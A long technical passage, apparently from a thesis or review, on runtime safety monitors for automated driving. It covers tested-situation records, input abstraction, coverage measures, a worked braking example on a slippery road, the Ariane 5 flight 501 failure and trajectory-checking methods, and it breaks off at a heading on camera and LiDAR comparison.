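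Exact agreement in both directions is hard to achieve. *Model-bounded monitoring of hybrid systems* (2021) guarantees only one direction. An alert can be false, but the absence of an alert proves safety, provided that the model covers everything the real system might do. For the lane-change assistant, this would mean that f_A permits an action only if it is safe in every detailed situation that shares the abstract description. The description Left, Behind, LOWER includes the case with the vehicle 3 m behind, so f_A would have to forbid the lane change whenever that description applied, even with the vehicle 60 m away. The monitor would no longer miss the dangerous lane change, but it would also flag many harmless ones.

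*Certified Control* (2021) describes this tension in general terms. A monitor should be verifiable, tolerant (it does not intervene needlessly) and sensitive (it keeps the vehicle safe in a wide range of typical conditions). A monitor that never lets the car move, for example, is sensitive but not tolerant. The paper argues that a conventional monitor with its own simplified perception cannot have all three properties. Mauritz's monitor uses the car's own perception instead, but simplifying the description of the scene involves a similar trade-off.

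### How much detail to keep

Adding the missing property fixes the 5 m/s example. If the requirement were at least three seconds before the other vehicle draws level, f_I could divide the distance by the closing speed and classify the result as SHORT or LONG. The vehicle 3 m behind would be classified as SHORT and the one 60 m behind as LONG.

Mauritz's method adds such detail only where a requirement needs it. For example, if a second rule sets a limit of 10 m/s, the method splits the range above 5 m/s into MID (5 to 10 m/s) and HIGHER (above 10 m/s).

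The quantitative monitor needs coarse descriptions of traffic, because if it kept every detail, a situation on the road would almost never match one from the tests. Three lanes and three positions, minus the car's own place, give eight zones around the car (Mauritz counts seven). With two categories of relative velocity, there are 16 possible descriptions of one vehicle and 256 of two. If the monitor instead stored relative velocity in steps of 0.1 m/s from −50 to 50 m/s, there would be about 8,000 descriptions of one vehicle and 64 million of two. The qualitative monitor does not have this problem, since a rule about a 5 m/s limit works just as well on exact speeds.

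In Ishii's experiments, a simulated car stayed within the limits on permitted actions less often when the position margin was too tight or the speed margin too loose. Ishii split drives on 163 routes into stretches, each ending when the car reached or passed a waypoint. With margins of 0.2 m for position and 0.8 m/s for speed, the car stayed within all the limits in about 99% of the stretches in which it reached the waypoint. Tightening the position margin to 0.05 m lowered this to about 91%. Loosening the speed margin to 3.2 m/s also lowered it, to about 95%, because other limits in the model depend on the same margin. These figures come from the simpler of two simulators and leave out the roughly 9% of stretches that did not meet the model's starting conditions.

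Ishii describes margins of 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s as "neither too strict nor too loose". But the margins also define what counts as reaching a waypoint, so changing them changes the target as well as the limits. At every setting in both simulators, the car reached the waypoint whenever it met the starting conditions and stayed within the limits.

### An error in a situation recorded as tested

The two monitors together can give a warning that neither gives alone. This happens when the quantitative monitor finds the current abstract situation in the tested-situation set but the conformity oracle returns false. If the rules have not changed since the test, f_A returns the same permitted set as it did then. The action taken in the test was in that set and the current action is not, so either the function has acted differently or the record is wrong.

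There are three ways this can come about:

- *The abstraction merged inputs that the function treats differently.* In the test, a vehicle was closing at 6 m/s from 20 m behind, and the assistant stayed in its lane. On the road, a vehicle closes at 6 m/s from 150 m behind, and the assistant pulls out. Both situations are Left, Behind, HIGHER, and the rule forbids the lane change in both, although the second is harmless.
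- *The recorded verdict was wrong.* The function broke a rule in the test, but someone stored the situation as passed.
- *The function's behaviour is not repeatable.* It may resolve ties arbitrarily, depend on what happened in earlier cycles, or have changed since the test through an update or further learning.

Mauritz conjectures that inadequacies in the abstraction will show up in the monitor's results. In the thesis's results, the column for situations that were tested but in which the behaviour was incorrect shows 0.0% for three drives in simulated traffic.

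An empty column is weak evidence that the abstraction is sound, because a warning appears only when the function does something that the rules forbid. The most dangerous errors produce no warning, because the abstraction treats a safe and an unsafe situation as the same and the rules permit the action in both. Suppose the assistant passes a test in which it pulls out ahead of a vehicle that is 60 m behind and closing at 4.9 m/s. The monitor records Left, Behind, LOWER as tested. On the road, the assistant pulls out with a vehicle 3 m behind. The situation matches the record and f_A permits the action, so the monitor reports correct behaviour in a tested situation.

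### What the monitor misses

The abstract function for the lane-change assistant starts with every action and removes those a rule forbids, so any action nobody thought to forbid stays in the set. Engineers could instead start with an empty set and add only the actions a rule allows. A forgotten case would then cause an alarm, but they would have to specify every circumstance in which each action is acceptable. Mauritz says that a fully verified monitor should not miss any violation of the requirements it covers, but this is true almost by definition and gives no assurance about requirements the engineers left out.

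Mauritz offers a partial remedy, an extra "out-of-range" value for objects or measurements that fit none of the defined categories. It works only if some values fall outside those categories, but LOWER and HIGHER together cover every possible number, so the monitor never uses the out-of-range value for relative velocity. In one of Mauritz's examples, f_I sorts a relative velocity of 120 m/s (432 km/h) into HIGHER. Such a reading is more likely to come from a sensor fault than from a real vehicle, and an upper limit on HIGHER would let the monitor flag it.

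The monitor can also accept an action that is safe but useless. All the assistant's rules restrict lane changes, so an assistant that never changed lanes would pass every check. Mauritz's car failed two tests without breaking a rule. In one of them, the car was in the middle lane of a three-lane motorway and had to reach an off-ramp through a convoy of closely spaced vehicles in the right lane, but it never changed lanes. The developers later corrected the fault.

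A rule that requires the car to be in the right lane by a certain distance before its exit would catch this. But if the convoy leaves no safe gap, another rule forbids the lane change, and no permitted action remains. The engineers would have to decide in advance which rule takes priority, and would presumably let the car miss its exit.

Ishii's proof includes progress. It shows that from any state the limits allow, as long as the car is moving and the waypoint is still ahead, some sequence of accelerations brings the car to the waypoint at the right speed. It does not show that Autoware's controller will choose that sequence, so Ishii also had to check the recordings to see whether the car arrived.

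## Recording tested situations and flagging untested ones

Mauritz gives the quantitative monitor two modes. The recording mode builds the set of tested situations during development, and the comparison mode searches that set while the vehicle is on the road.

### Recording and comparison

In recording mode, the monitor runs beside the function in simulated tests:

1. In each processing cycle, f_I converts the function's input into an abstract situation.
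2. The monitor stores the situation unless it has already done so.
3. If the conformity oracle and the test engineer both accept the result, the test's situations join the tested-situation set. Otherwise the developers correct the function or the test case and run the test again.

A car that follows a lorry for ten seconds goes through 1,000 cycles of 10 milliseconds but may produce only one abstract situation, so dropping repeats saves a lot of space. Mauritz's team kept one readable file per test and combined the files when the monitor started. With separate files, developers can withdraw a test later found to be faulty.

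The set does not show how often each situation came up, so a situation that lasted for one cycle of one test has the same status as one that came up in fifty tests. *Situation coverage*, as *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025) describes it, can include these counts.

In comparison mode, the monitor adds each new situation to a *ring buffer*, a fixed-size store in which the newest entry replaces the oldest. It then searches the set of tested situations. If it finds no match, it raises an alarm and logs the situation and the buffer's contents, so that engineers can see what led to it. It does not add the situation to the set, because it would then raise no alarm the next time the situation occurred, even though the situation was still untested.

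Engineers can also use comparison mode during development. Running it on a proposed test shows how many new situations the test would add, which helps them put together a small but varied test suite. They can run it on real traffic with an empty set to log every situation that occurs, then build their first tests from that log.

### When two situations count as equal

An abstract situation is a collection of objects, each with several properties, so engineers have to write their own equality test for it. Mauritz's test compares every property of every object with the same property of the corresponding object in each stored situation. With *n* stored situations of at most *m* objects, this takes up to about *n* × *m* comparisons per cycle.

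The equality test for corresponding situations has to ignore the order of the vehicles and their tracking numbers. Suppose a development test included vehicle 17 at Ego, Before, LOWER and vehicle 23 at Left, Behind, HIGHER. If the perception software on the road reports the same two descriptions in the opposite order, as vehicles 4 and 9, the situations should match. The equality test still has to count the vehicles, because two cars behind on the left are not the same situation as one.

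Ignoring the order also makes the set smaller. With 16 possible descriptions per vehicle, six vehicles give about 16.8 million situations if order matters and 54,264 if it doesn't. If the program sorts the descriptions first, it can also look a situation up directly by its hash, a short code calculated from the content, instead of searching the whole set.

The monitor compares one moment at a time, so it raises no alarm when tested situations occur in an untested order. Suppose the tests included a vehicle behind the car in the left lane and, separately, one behind it in the car's own lane. If a driver behind the car later swerves back and forth between those lanes on the road, every moment matches a test, but a function that predicts other vehicles' movements from earlier cycles could still respond badly.

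### Why a new version needs a new record

The set of tested situations applies to only one version of the function, because a new version may act differently in the same situations. Mauritz therefore rules out using the old record with a changed function. This includes small corrections, because the monitor treats the function as a black box and cannot be used to determine in advance which behaviour a correction left unchanged. Developers can rerun all the tests to record a new set. By this standard, if a function keeps learning on the road, any record of its tested situations soon becomes invalid.

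A change in the requirements can also make the set unusable. If a new rule splits HIGHER into MID and HIGHER, an old entry marked HIGHER does not show which of the two came up in the test. If the team kept the detailed inputs, it can pass them through the new abstraction and check the old results against the new rule. Otherwise, it has to repeat the tests.

### Combining the two verdicts

Mauritz treats the function as safe in the current situation only if its action is permitted and the situation is in the set. The two monitors together have four possible results:

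| | Tested | Not tested |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted | Treat as safe. No change needed. | Safety unknown. Build new tests from the log. |
| Forbidden | The test record and the current verdict conflict. Check the abstraction, the rules and the record. | The function broke a rule in a new situation. Find the fault, correct it and add tests. |

*Permitted but not tested* indicates a gap in the tests, not necessarily a fault. The car may be doing something harmless, such as staying behind a slow vehicle when engineers would have expected it to overtake. Developers have no error to trace yet, so they build a test from the log, and its result shows whether the function needs work.

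A *forbidden and not tested* result gives developers a specific failure to explain. The cause may lie in the requirements, the design or the code. Fixing a coding error changes only the code, but fixing a wrong requirement also means revising the design, the safety analysis and the monitor's rules. The corrected version must then pass the new tests and all the old ones.

Mauritz treats *forbidden but tested* as a sign of a fault in the input abstraction or the abstract function, although a wrong test record or unrepeatable behaviour can also cause it. A sensible first step is to compare the detailed inputs from the test and the road. If they differ in a property that matters, such as a vehicle's distance, the team has to add it to the abstraction and record the set of tested situations again. If they don't, the developers can check the software version and the stored test result before looking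 for random behaviour.

"Treat as safe" applies only to the monitored function, and only if the abstraction is sound.

### How fast the combinations grow

If a situation has ten properties with five possible values each, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. An eleventh property raises this to about 49 million. Even if every test added 30 new situations, covering the ten properties would take more than 325,000 tests. Computers could run that many simulations, but Mauritz also wants an engineer to judge each one. At five minutes per test, that would take about 27,000 hours.

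Some combinations of driving conditions are impossible, such as heavy rain on a dry road, and others are too rare to be worth testing. Even so, *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that it is impossible to list every conceivable driving situation. Car makers often use the classification tree method, which divides each input into classes and combines the classes, but the paper describes tree-like structures as too simple for a complex operational design domain.

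In Mauritz's case study, the hand-made tests covered less than 1.6% of the situations on two motorway drives, so a monitor that requires an exact match with a tested situation would raise many alarms. Engineers therefore have reason to accept situations that only resemble a tested one, but which situations the monitor flags then depends on how they define resemblance.

### Exact matches, ranges and distances

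Suppose a car passed one test at 130 km/h on a dry road, with a friction coefficient of 0.8, and another at 40 km/h on snow, with a coefficient of 0.2. The braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), where *v* is the speed, *μ* the friction coefficient and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. It was about 83 m in the first test and 31 m in the second.

Engineers could compare new situations with these tests in three ways:

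- *Exact match*: divide speed at 80 km/h and friction at 0.5 into LOW and HIGH, and accept only pairs that came up in a test.
- *Separate ranges*: accept any speed from 40 to 130 km/h and any friction from 0.2 to 0.8.
- *Distance*: divide each difference by the width of the tested range (90 km/h or 0.6), and accept a situation if its straight-line distance from the nearest test is at most 0.2.

| New situation | Braking distance | Exact match | Separate ranges | Distance |
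|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 km/h, friction 0.75 | 76 m | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| 130 km/h, friction 0.2 | 332 m | Flag | Accept | Flag |
| 180 km/h, friction 0.8 | 159 m | Accept | Flag | Flag |
| 40 km/h, friction 0.8 | 8 m | Flag | Accept | Flag |

Separate ranges fail badly in the second row, where the car needs four times the longest braking distance in any test. They accept this situation because the tests included high speed and low friction, though never together. Exact matching flags the combination but accepts 180 km/h, because its HIGH category has no upper limit. The distance method flags both, but it also flags a slow car on a dry road, which is easier to stop than the car in either test.

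Distance also depends on how the variables are scaled. Without scaling, a difference of 10 km/h would count as 10 and the difference between dry asphalt and snow as 0.6, so the method would place 130 km/h on snow closer to the tests than 120 km/h on a nearly dry road.

Descriptions of the operational design domain often give a separate range for each condition. A domain that permits speeds up to 130 km/h and permits snow has the same gap as the ranges in the example, unless it also limits speed on snow. According to *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026), researchers increasingly use the domain at runtime as well as stating it before the car goes into service, so that the car can reduce its functions as it approaches a limit. DLR, for example, proposes using its scenario monitor to hand control to the driver when conditions no longer fit the domain, and is developing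 the monitor further to detect new driving scenarios.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, distinguish the ranges of a domain's parameters from the relations between them. They consider many of these relations almost impossible for experts to write down in advance, and derive the domain from recorded data instead. Each recorded point *i* gives a new situation *x* a score α_i(*x*), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The scores combine as follows:

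α(*x*) = 1 − (1 − α₁(*x*)) × (1 − α₂(*x*)) × … × (1 − α_N(*x*))

Two points that each give a score of 0.5 produce a total of 0.75. The situation counts as inside the domain if the total reaches a threshold. Christensen and colleagues set this threshold using recorded points they had held back, and might allow the method to exclude 10% of them. Isolated points have a narrower influence, so one unusual recording adds little to the domain. Because the score falls gradually, a monitor can issue a warning before the situation leaves the domain.

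They tried the method on data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system and compared it with a *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains all the points. For the vertical part of the system, they withheld one region of the data. The convex hull wrongly accepted 54.7% of the points they checked there, and their method accepted 4.2%. Supplying points from the region as examples to exclude reduced their method's figure to 0.55%.

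The method was much worse at recognising valid situations. With the threshold set to exclude 10% of held-back points, it accepted only 59% of valid situations for the vertical part of the system and 46% for the horizontal part, because the recordings did not cover large parts of the domain. A monitor built this way would raise many unnecessary alarms, though these are safer than missed ones.

Christensen and colleagues point out that their domain shows where data are dense, not where operation is safe. To use the method for a tested-situation set, engineers would have to supply only situations from passed tests and assume that the function behaves similarly in nearby situations. Exact matching relies on the same assumption within each category, but engineers choose the category boundaries from the requirements.

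*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the limits of the whole system's domain do not always match the limits of the data relevant to its learned parts. For example, a domain may include dusk even though hardly any training images were taken then. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) therefore derives from the data a readable description of the conditions in which an object detector was reliable.

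### Coverage figures that hide combinations

The weakness of separate ranges also affects test coverage figures. In *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025) simulated more than 1,000 encounters between a car and other road users. They divided five parameters into intervals: seven for the car's speed, five for the pedestrian's or cyclist's speed, eight for the angle of approach, nine for the distance and six for the time of appearance. Their tests reached every interval of every parameter, and they report 100% coverage of the parameter space.

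These intervals form 7 × 5 × 8 × 9 × 6 = 15,120 combinations. A thousand tests, each of a different combination, would cover about 7% of them, but nine well-chosen tests could score 100%. Chandra Shekar and Arab also report that they tested 87% of the combinations they had identified as critical, such as high speed with little time before a collision. This figure is more informative about the tests, although its usefulness depends on how completely they identified the critical combinations.

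A compromise is to count pairs. Ten properties with five values each have 1,125 pairs of values, a manageable number. A pairwise check would reveal that nobody had tested high speed on snow, but it would miss a problem that arises only when three conditions occur together. Mühlenstädt and Bause (2026), in *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving*, say that coverage arguments usually consider one factor at a time, or combinations of two or three at most.

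One approach represents a whole traffic scene as a graph. Each road user is a node, and each link shows a relation such as following, driving alongside or coming the other way. Each scene is then searched for 18 smaller patterns, such as a vehicle ahead with another alongside. This works for any number of vehicles, but a scene counts as a match even if it contains additional road users. That is convenient for describing a collection of scenes, but it makes a match risky evidence that a situation has been tested, since the additional road user may be the one that matters. The approach also uses a neural network to turn whole graphs into points, with similar graphs placed closer together.

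Mühlenstädt and Bause compared 17,000 real scenes from six American cities with 2,050 scenes of randomly generated traffic in a simulator. A vehicle pulling out of the lane ahead at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. Simple following was more common in the simulator (42.3%) than in the real scenes (31.8%). The simulator also had gaps within patterns that appeared in both sets. For instance, in simulated scenes with one vehicle ahead and another alongside, the one alongside rarely drove at 12 to 15 m/s.

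*What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes two coverage measures by de Gelder and colleagues. The first is how much of the operational design domain the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the driving data a catalogue of scenarios covers. The quantitative monitor is closer to the second because it starts from what the car encounters on the road. It can show that a situation is missing from the tests only after the car has encountered it.

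### From a logged situation to a new test

Mauritz's method reconstructs the scene for the simulator, which needs a sequence of events with exact numbers, because a log entry describes a few moments in broad categories. Replaying the recorded sensor data would not work as a test, since the data stops being valid as soon as the car acts differently than it did during the recording.

Developers first group entries from one continuous stretch of driving and remove consecutive repeats. They then work out which manoeuvres could have led from each situation to the next. Suppose one entry records a vehicle behind the car in its own lane and another behind it in the left lane, and the next records only a vehicle behind it in the left lane. The vehicle in the car's lane may have dropped out of sensor range, or the left vehicle may have dropped back and the other taken its place. Both explanations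 fit the log, and both could make useful tests.

Mauritz proposes searching these possibilities as a tree. The program applies each possible manoeuvre to the automated car, then to each other vehicle in turn, and discards branches that contradict the next logged situation. It also considers "ghost" vehicles just outside sensor range, because one of them may have driven into view.

Long sequences are hard to simulate because a small timing error at the start can prevent a later manoeuvre from happening. Developers therefore cut them into short scenarios, each starting early enough to show how the problem arose and ending late enough to show whether the car reached a safe state. They can also join pieces from different drives that share a situation, but must then check that the resulting traffic is realistic.

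The last step is to choose values for everything the abstraction discarded. For a vehicle logged as Left, Behind, LOWER, the choices might be:

| Missing value | Possible choices |
|---|---|
| Distance behind the car | 3, 60 or 150 m |
| Closing speed | 0, 2.5 or 4.9 m/s |
| The car's own speed | 80 or 130 km/h |
| Shape of the road | Straight, or a curve with a radius of 280 m (the minimum Mauritz gives for German motorways) |

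These values turn one test scenario into 36 test cases. Mauritz suggests testing values at the boundaries of each category, but the recording procedure does not require the function to pass all of them. If engineers run only the case with the vehicle 60 m behind and the function passes, the situation (Left, Behind, LOWER) is added to the tested-situation set. The monitor then stops flagging that situation, even if the vehicle in the original log was 3 m behind. It would be safer to add the situation only after the function has passed the hardest cases. Saving the detailed inputs with each log entry would let engineers include the original values in those cases.

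Mauritz's team built seven scenarios by hand from one motorway drive, with one test case for each, and did not use the tree search. The automatic part of the method is therefore still a proposal.

The supply of logs is another limit. Engineers can collect them within hours or weeks of a field test, but a customer's car without a wireless connection may not reach a workshop for months or years. Most entries will also come from everyday traffic, so the tests improve fastest for routine driving. Mauritz suggests using the logs to find the roads that produce the most new situations and planning further test drives there.

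## Worked example: a trajectory calculation outside its specified inputs

A function can calculate correctly and still produce a dangerous plan if the calculation relies on a condition that no longer holds. Mauritz gives this as a reason to monitor situations as well as actions.

### A braking plan on a slippery road

In this constructed example, the specification of a car's braking planner covers friction coefficients of 0.6 and above, which includes dry asphalt and much wet asphalt, but not snow. The planner always calculates with 0.6, the lowest value in its specification. The car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) on a road with a friction coefficient of 0.3 when a stationary lorry comes into view 50 m ahead.

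The braking distance is *v*²/(2*μg*), with *g* = 9.81 m/s² and reaction time left out:

1. The planner calculates 20² / (2 × 0.6 × 9.81) ≈ 34 m. Its plan ends 16 m before the lorry.
2. On the real road, stopping takes 20² / (2 × 0.3 × 9.81) ≈ 68 m, which is 18 m too far.
3. After 50 m of braking, the car's speed is √(20² − 2 × 0.3 × 9.81 × 50) = √(400 − 294) ≈ 10 m/s.

The car hits the lorry at about 37 km/h. By then it has lost almost three quarters of its kinetic energy but only about half its speed.

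The planner has not malfunctioned. A second computer running the same formula would also get 34 m, so comparing the two results would show no discrepancy.

When the lorry appears, the car is already going too fast to stop in time. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, the highest speed from which it can stop within 50 m is about 17 m/s (62 km/h). A useful alarm therefore has to come before the lorry appears, early enough for the car to slow from 20 to 17 m/s. At a gentle 1 m/s², that takes a little over 50 m.

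### Four ways to handle friction

Suppose the qualitative monitor has one rule, that a braking plan must end before the nearest obstacle. The output abstraction f_O reduces the planned trajectory to the distance at which it ends, 34 m. The abstract function f_A permits every plan that ends within 50 m. The tested-situation set includes stops from this speed and distance, all on roads with friction of at least 0.6.

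Whether either monitor raises an alarm depends on what the team has done with friction:

| Friction is | Qualitative monitor | Quantitative monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Measured and part of the abstract situation | No alarm | Alarm |
| Measured but left out of the abstract situation | No alarm | No alarm |
| Not measured | No alarm | No alarm |
| Used by the permitted-action rule | Alarm | Alarm |

In this case, friction is part of the abstract situation, and the input abstraction f_I sorts it into NORMAL (0.6 and above) and LOW. Every test had NORMAL friction, so the quantitative monitor raises an alarm as soon as the car reaches the slippery stretch, even with no lorry in view. If the alarm comes early enough, the car has room to slow down. The qualitative monitor raises no alarm because 34 m is less than 50 m. This is the "permitted but not tested" case in the verdict table.

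The alarm depends on where the team puts the boundary between categories. If the team set it at 0.2, to separate ice from everything else, snow at 0.3 would count as NORMAL and match the tests. A later test could also remove the alarm. If f_I describes any obstacle closer than 100 m as NEAR, then after a passed test on snow with the lorry 90 m away, the scene with the lorry at 50 m would also count as tested.

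The car may have a friction reading that f_I leaves out of the abstract situation. The scene then matches a test on a dry road, so the rule permits the plan. The abstraction is unsound because it treats a situation that ends in a safe stop and one that ends in a collision as the same. This could easily happen in Mauritz's method if the experts select only rules about obstacles, because the planner's friction limit is then not monitored. Teams should therefore include the limits on a function's inputs among the monitored requirements. A separate range check on the friction reading would also catch the problem, without any record of tests.

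If the car does not measure friction, the monitors raise no alarm for the same reason, but the remedy is harder because the car needs a new source of information. Cars usually estimate friction from how their tyres respond, and the estimate is weak while a car is cruising. The team could add a substitute, such as the outside temperature, to the abstract situation. It could also compare the braking that the planner requests with the braking that the car achieves, here 5.9 and 2.9 m/s². That check works only once the car is braking, and by then the car can no longer stop before reaching the lorry.

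If the rule uses the measured friction, it permits only plans that end before the lorry and are possible at that friction. At a friction coefficient of 0.3, a plan must be at least 68 m long to be possible and less than 50 m long to avoid the lorry. No plan meets both conditions, so the conformity oracle rejects the 34 m plan. The permitted set is empty here because the car was already going too fast for the road, although an empty set can also mean that the requirements conflict.

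The quantitative monitor also raises an alarm. f_A receives only the abstract situation, so a rule can use friction only if f_I includes it. If it does, the quantitative monitor also compares friction with the tests. The qualitative monitor would raise an alarm alone only if someone had tested this combination, or if the two monitors used different abstractions.

This rule applies only to braking plans, so it can't trigger an alarm until the planner produces such a plan. A rule about speed would trigger an alarm sooner. It could require the car to be able to stop within the road it can see is clear. On the slippery stretch, the car would violate that rule whenever it was travelling at 20 m/s with less than 68 m of clear road ahead.

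Both monitors would also raise some unnecessary alarms. At a friction coefficient of 0.5, for example, the car would stop after 41 m, later than planned but still short of the lorry. Both monitors would raise an alarm anyway, because the situation is outside the tests and the car could not stop within the planned 34 m.

Aniculaesei and Elhajji's traffic light rules depend on the car's stopping distance. They intended to include rain and fog in their evaluation, but their simulator did not allow it, so their results give no evidence of how the rules perform when weather changes that distance.

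### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that had worked on the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

Two identical inertial reference units, one active and one on standby, measured the rocket's orientation and movement. Their software included a routine that aligned the unit before lift-off. Its results were meaningless in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, this had allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped at the last moment, and the launch team had used it once, in 1989. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but the developers kept it so that the new rocket would share software with its predecessor.

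The routine calculated a value related to horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the value could not exceed this limit while the routine was running. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value became too large and the conversion failed.

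Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the unit's computer within its maximum workload target of 80%. They reasoned that the other three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was wrong for the variable involved here. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data in this analysis. The project partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification.

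Nobody tested the unit with that trajectory before the launch. The supplier's environmental tests were rigorous and went beyond the conditions expected on Ariane 5, but they did not reproduce the rocket's flight. Simulations of the whole flight used software models instead of the two real units, because engineers considered the units already qualified and the simulation facility could not generate precise enough test signals for them. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on the unit's earlier qualification and its use on Ariane 4. It concluded that a ground test with simulated flight signals would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

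The specification required each unit to shut down its processor after any software exception, an error that interrupts normal execution. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The active unit then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer interpreted as flight data. Like the braking planner, the main computer was calculating from an input that did not match actual conditions. It commanded a large correction for a deviation that had not occurred, and the engine nozzles swung to their limits.

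### What an input check would have flagged

An input check could have compared the rocket's horizontal velocity with the range recorded on Ariane 4. If velocity had grown steadily on both rockets, Ariane 5 would have passed Ariane 4's 40-second value about 8 seconds after lift-off. If it had grown with the square of time, this would have taken about 18 seconds. These are rough estimates, but in both cases the alarm would have come more than 10 seconds before the failure.

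The unit's specification stated no such limit. The board criticised the specification for omitting restrictions that came from how the software was written, so a monitor built only from it would have had no such limit to check. The quantitative approach has the advantage that a record of tested values does not need a stated limit, but the team would still have had to choose velocity as one of the properties to record. The value that overflowed was internal to the unit, so a black-box monitor could not have read it directly.

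The best time to make this comparison was before launch. Unlike a car's developers, who cannot know every road the car will meet, Ariane 5's engineers had a planned trajectory. They could have run the monitor's comparison mode on a simulated flight along that trajectory and received the alarm while they could still change the software.

An alarm alone would not have saved the rocket in flight, since the rocket could not slow down or stop. Switching to the other unit would not have helped either, because it ran the same software on nearly the same measurements. Duplicate units protect against random hardware faults, but not against a design error that both contain. Restarting a unit was not feasible because recalculating its orientation in flight would have been too difficult.

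The software detected the failed conversion, but the specification required it to respond by shutting down the processor, which made the loss inevitable. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board suggested that the units could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's orientation. *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency's summary of the Board's report, lists planned corrections that include switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, keeping the processor running when it detects a fault, and simulating real trajectories on the unit's electronics. The first correction would have prevented this failure without any monitor.

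### Checking the planned trajectory itself

Some monitors check the planned trajectory itself rather than whether the situation was tested. In the doctoral thesis *Runtime Monitoring for Safe Automated Driving Systems* (Mälardalen University, 2020), Mehmed calls one such method *safe driving envelope verification*. It checks that the trajectory does not lead to a collision with an obstacle on the road and does not cross the road edge.

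*Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation* (Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević) describes how the check works. The main driving system plans a trajectory. A separate, simpler system uses sensor data to calculate the free space, the area in which the car can safely move. A checker passes the trajectory to the steering and brakes only if all of it lies inside that free space.

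This adds three things to the two monitors. The free space comes from separate processing, so the check can catch a plan that ignores an obstacle the main system overlooked. The check also uses the trajectory's positions, whereas the lane-change monitor reduces the plan to a lane. Unlike a record of tested situations, the check remains usable when the planner changes. *Online Verification Enabling Approval of Driving Functions*, which describes such a checker for an autonomous race car, is aimed partly at software that developers change often.

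The separate processing also causes false alarms. If the simpler system draws a larger box around a parked car than the main system, a safe trajectory may cross the edge of the larger box. The checker then rejects the trajectory, and if the response is sudden braking, the vehicle behind may crash into the autonomous one. Mehmed and colleagues therefore send the monitor's free space to the planner, which plans only within the area that both systems classify as free. They proved in a formal model that when the main system works correctly, the checker rejects its trajectory only if the monitor is faulty.

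The proof assumes that the planner can always find a trajectory within the shared area when both systems work. On the street with a van on each side, a cautious monitor might treat the narrow gap between them as impassable. The car could still satisfy both systems by stopping, but it would not get through. The proof also does not cover cases in which the monitor accepts an unsafe trajectory.

The braking plan ends after 34 m, inside the free space and on the road, so it satisfies both rules. The check shows that the plan is safe if the car follows it, but the car cannot follow it on this road. Mehmed and colleagues assume that the main system and the monitor fail independently, but here neither has failed. The plan and the check rely on the same wrong assumption about the road.

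A monitor can also check whether the car can physically follow its planned trajectory. *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (Moller, Neher and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that tests each trajectory against limits on acceleration, curvature and rate of turning. The prototype runs on its own processor, takes about 1.1 milliseconds per trajectory, and reports a fault if no new trajectory arrives in time. It does not yet check for collisions, and the published measurements cover its speed but not how many dangerous trajectories it catches.

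The prototype's acceleration limit does not depend on the current friction. If the limit were 8 m/s², a reasonable figure for a dry road, the planned braking of 5.9 m/s² would pass. The curvature limit comes from the steering geometry. For a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 m and a maximum steering angle of 35°, it permits a turn of 4 m radius at any speed. At 20 m/s, that turn would require a sideways acceleration of 100 m/s², about ten times gravity. Moller and colleagues include sideways acceleration only in a comfort score, not among the limits a trajectory must meet.

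*An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, by Pek, Koschi and Althoff, describes a method that allows for more of the uncertainty. It verifies each planned trajectory while accounting for measurement errors, the possible behaviour of other road users and disturbances to the car itself. Pek and Althoff tried a verification method of this kind in a BMW 7-series test car and report that it runs in real time. In the braking example, such a method would reject the plan only if the disturbances it allowed for included a road this slippery.

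If the car cannot measure friction, engineers have to choose a value for the check to use. With a value of 0.3, the check would reject the braking plan, but it would also limit the car to 62 km/h on dry roads wherever visibility was only 50 m. Ice can have a friction coefficient of about 0.1, and using that value would lower the limit to 36 km/h.

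## Monitoring learned perception, which has no complete specification

### Training data in place of a specification

The braking planner follows a formula, and its specification states which friction values the formula covers. A neural network that recognises objects in camera images has no comparable specification. Developers collect labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs match most of the labels.

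It is easy to state a goal for perception, such as that the car must detect every pedestrian within 50 m. Aslam and colleagues (2026) describe translating such goals into requirements on pixels as a major open problem, because people appear in so many postures and visual conditions. Developers therefore commonly treat the labelled data as the specification, as Cheng, Gulati and Yan observe in *Architecting Dependable Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2019). The labels cover only a finite set of images, and some of them are wrong.

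A monitor on the road also has no record of where the pedestrians really are. The Clausthal function monitor therefore checks whether perception models agree instead of applying rules about the correct output, and the anomaly monitor uses the training images instead of the tested-situation set.

### Comparing a camera with a LiDAR

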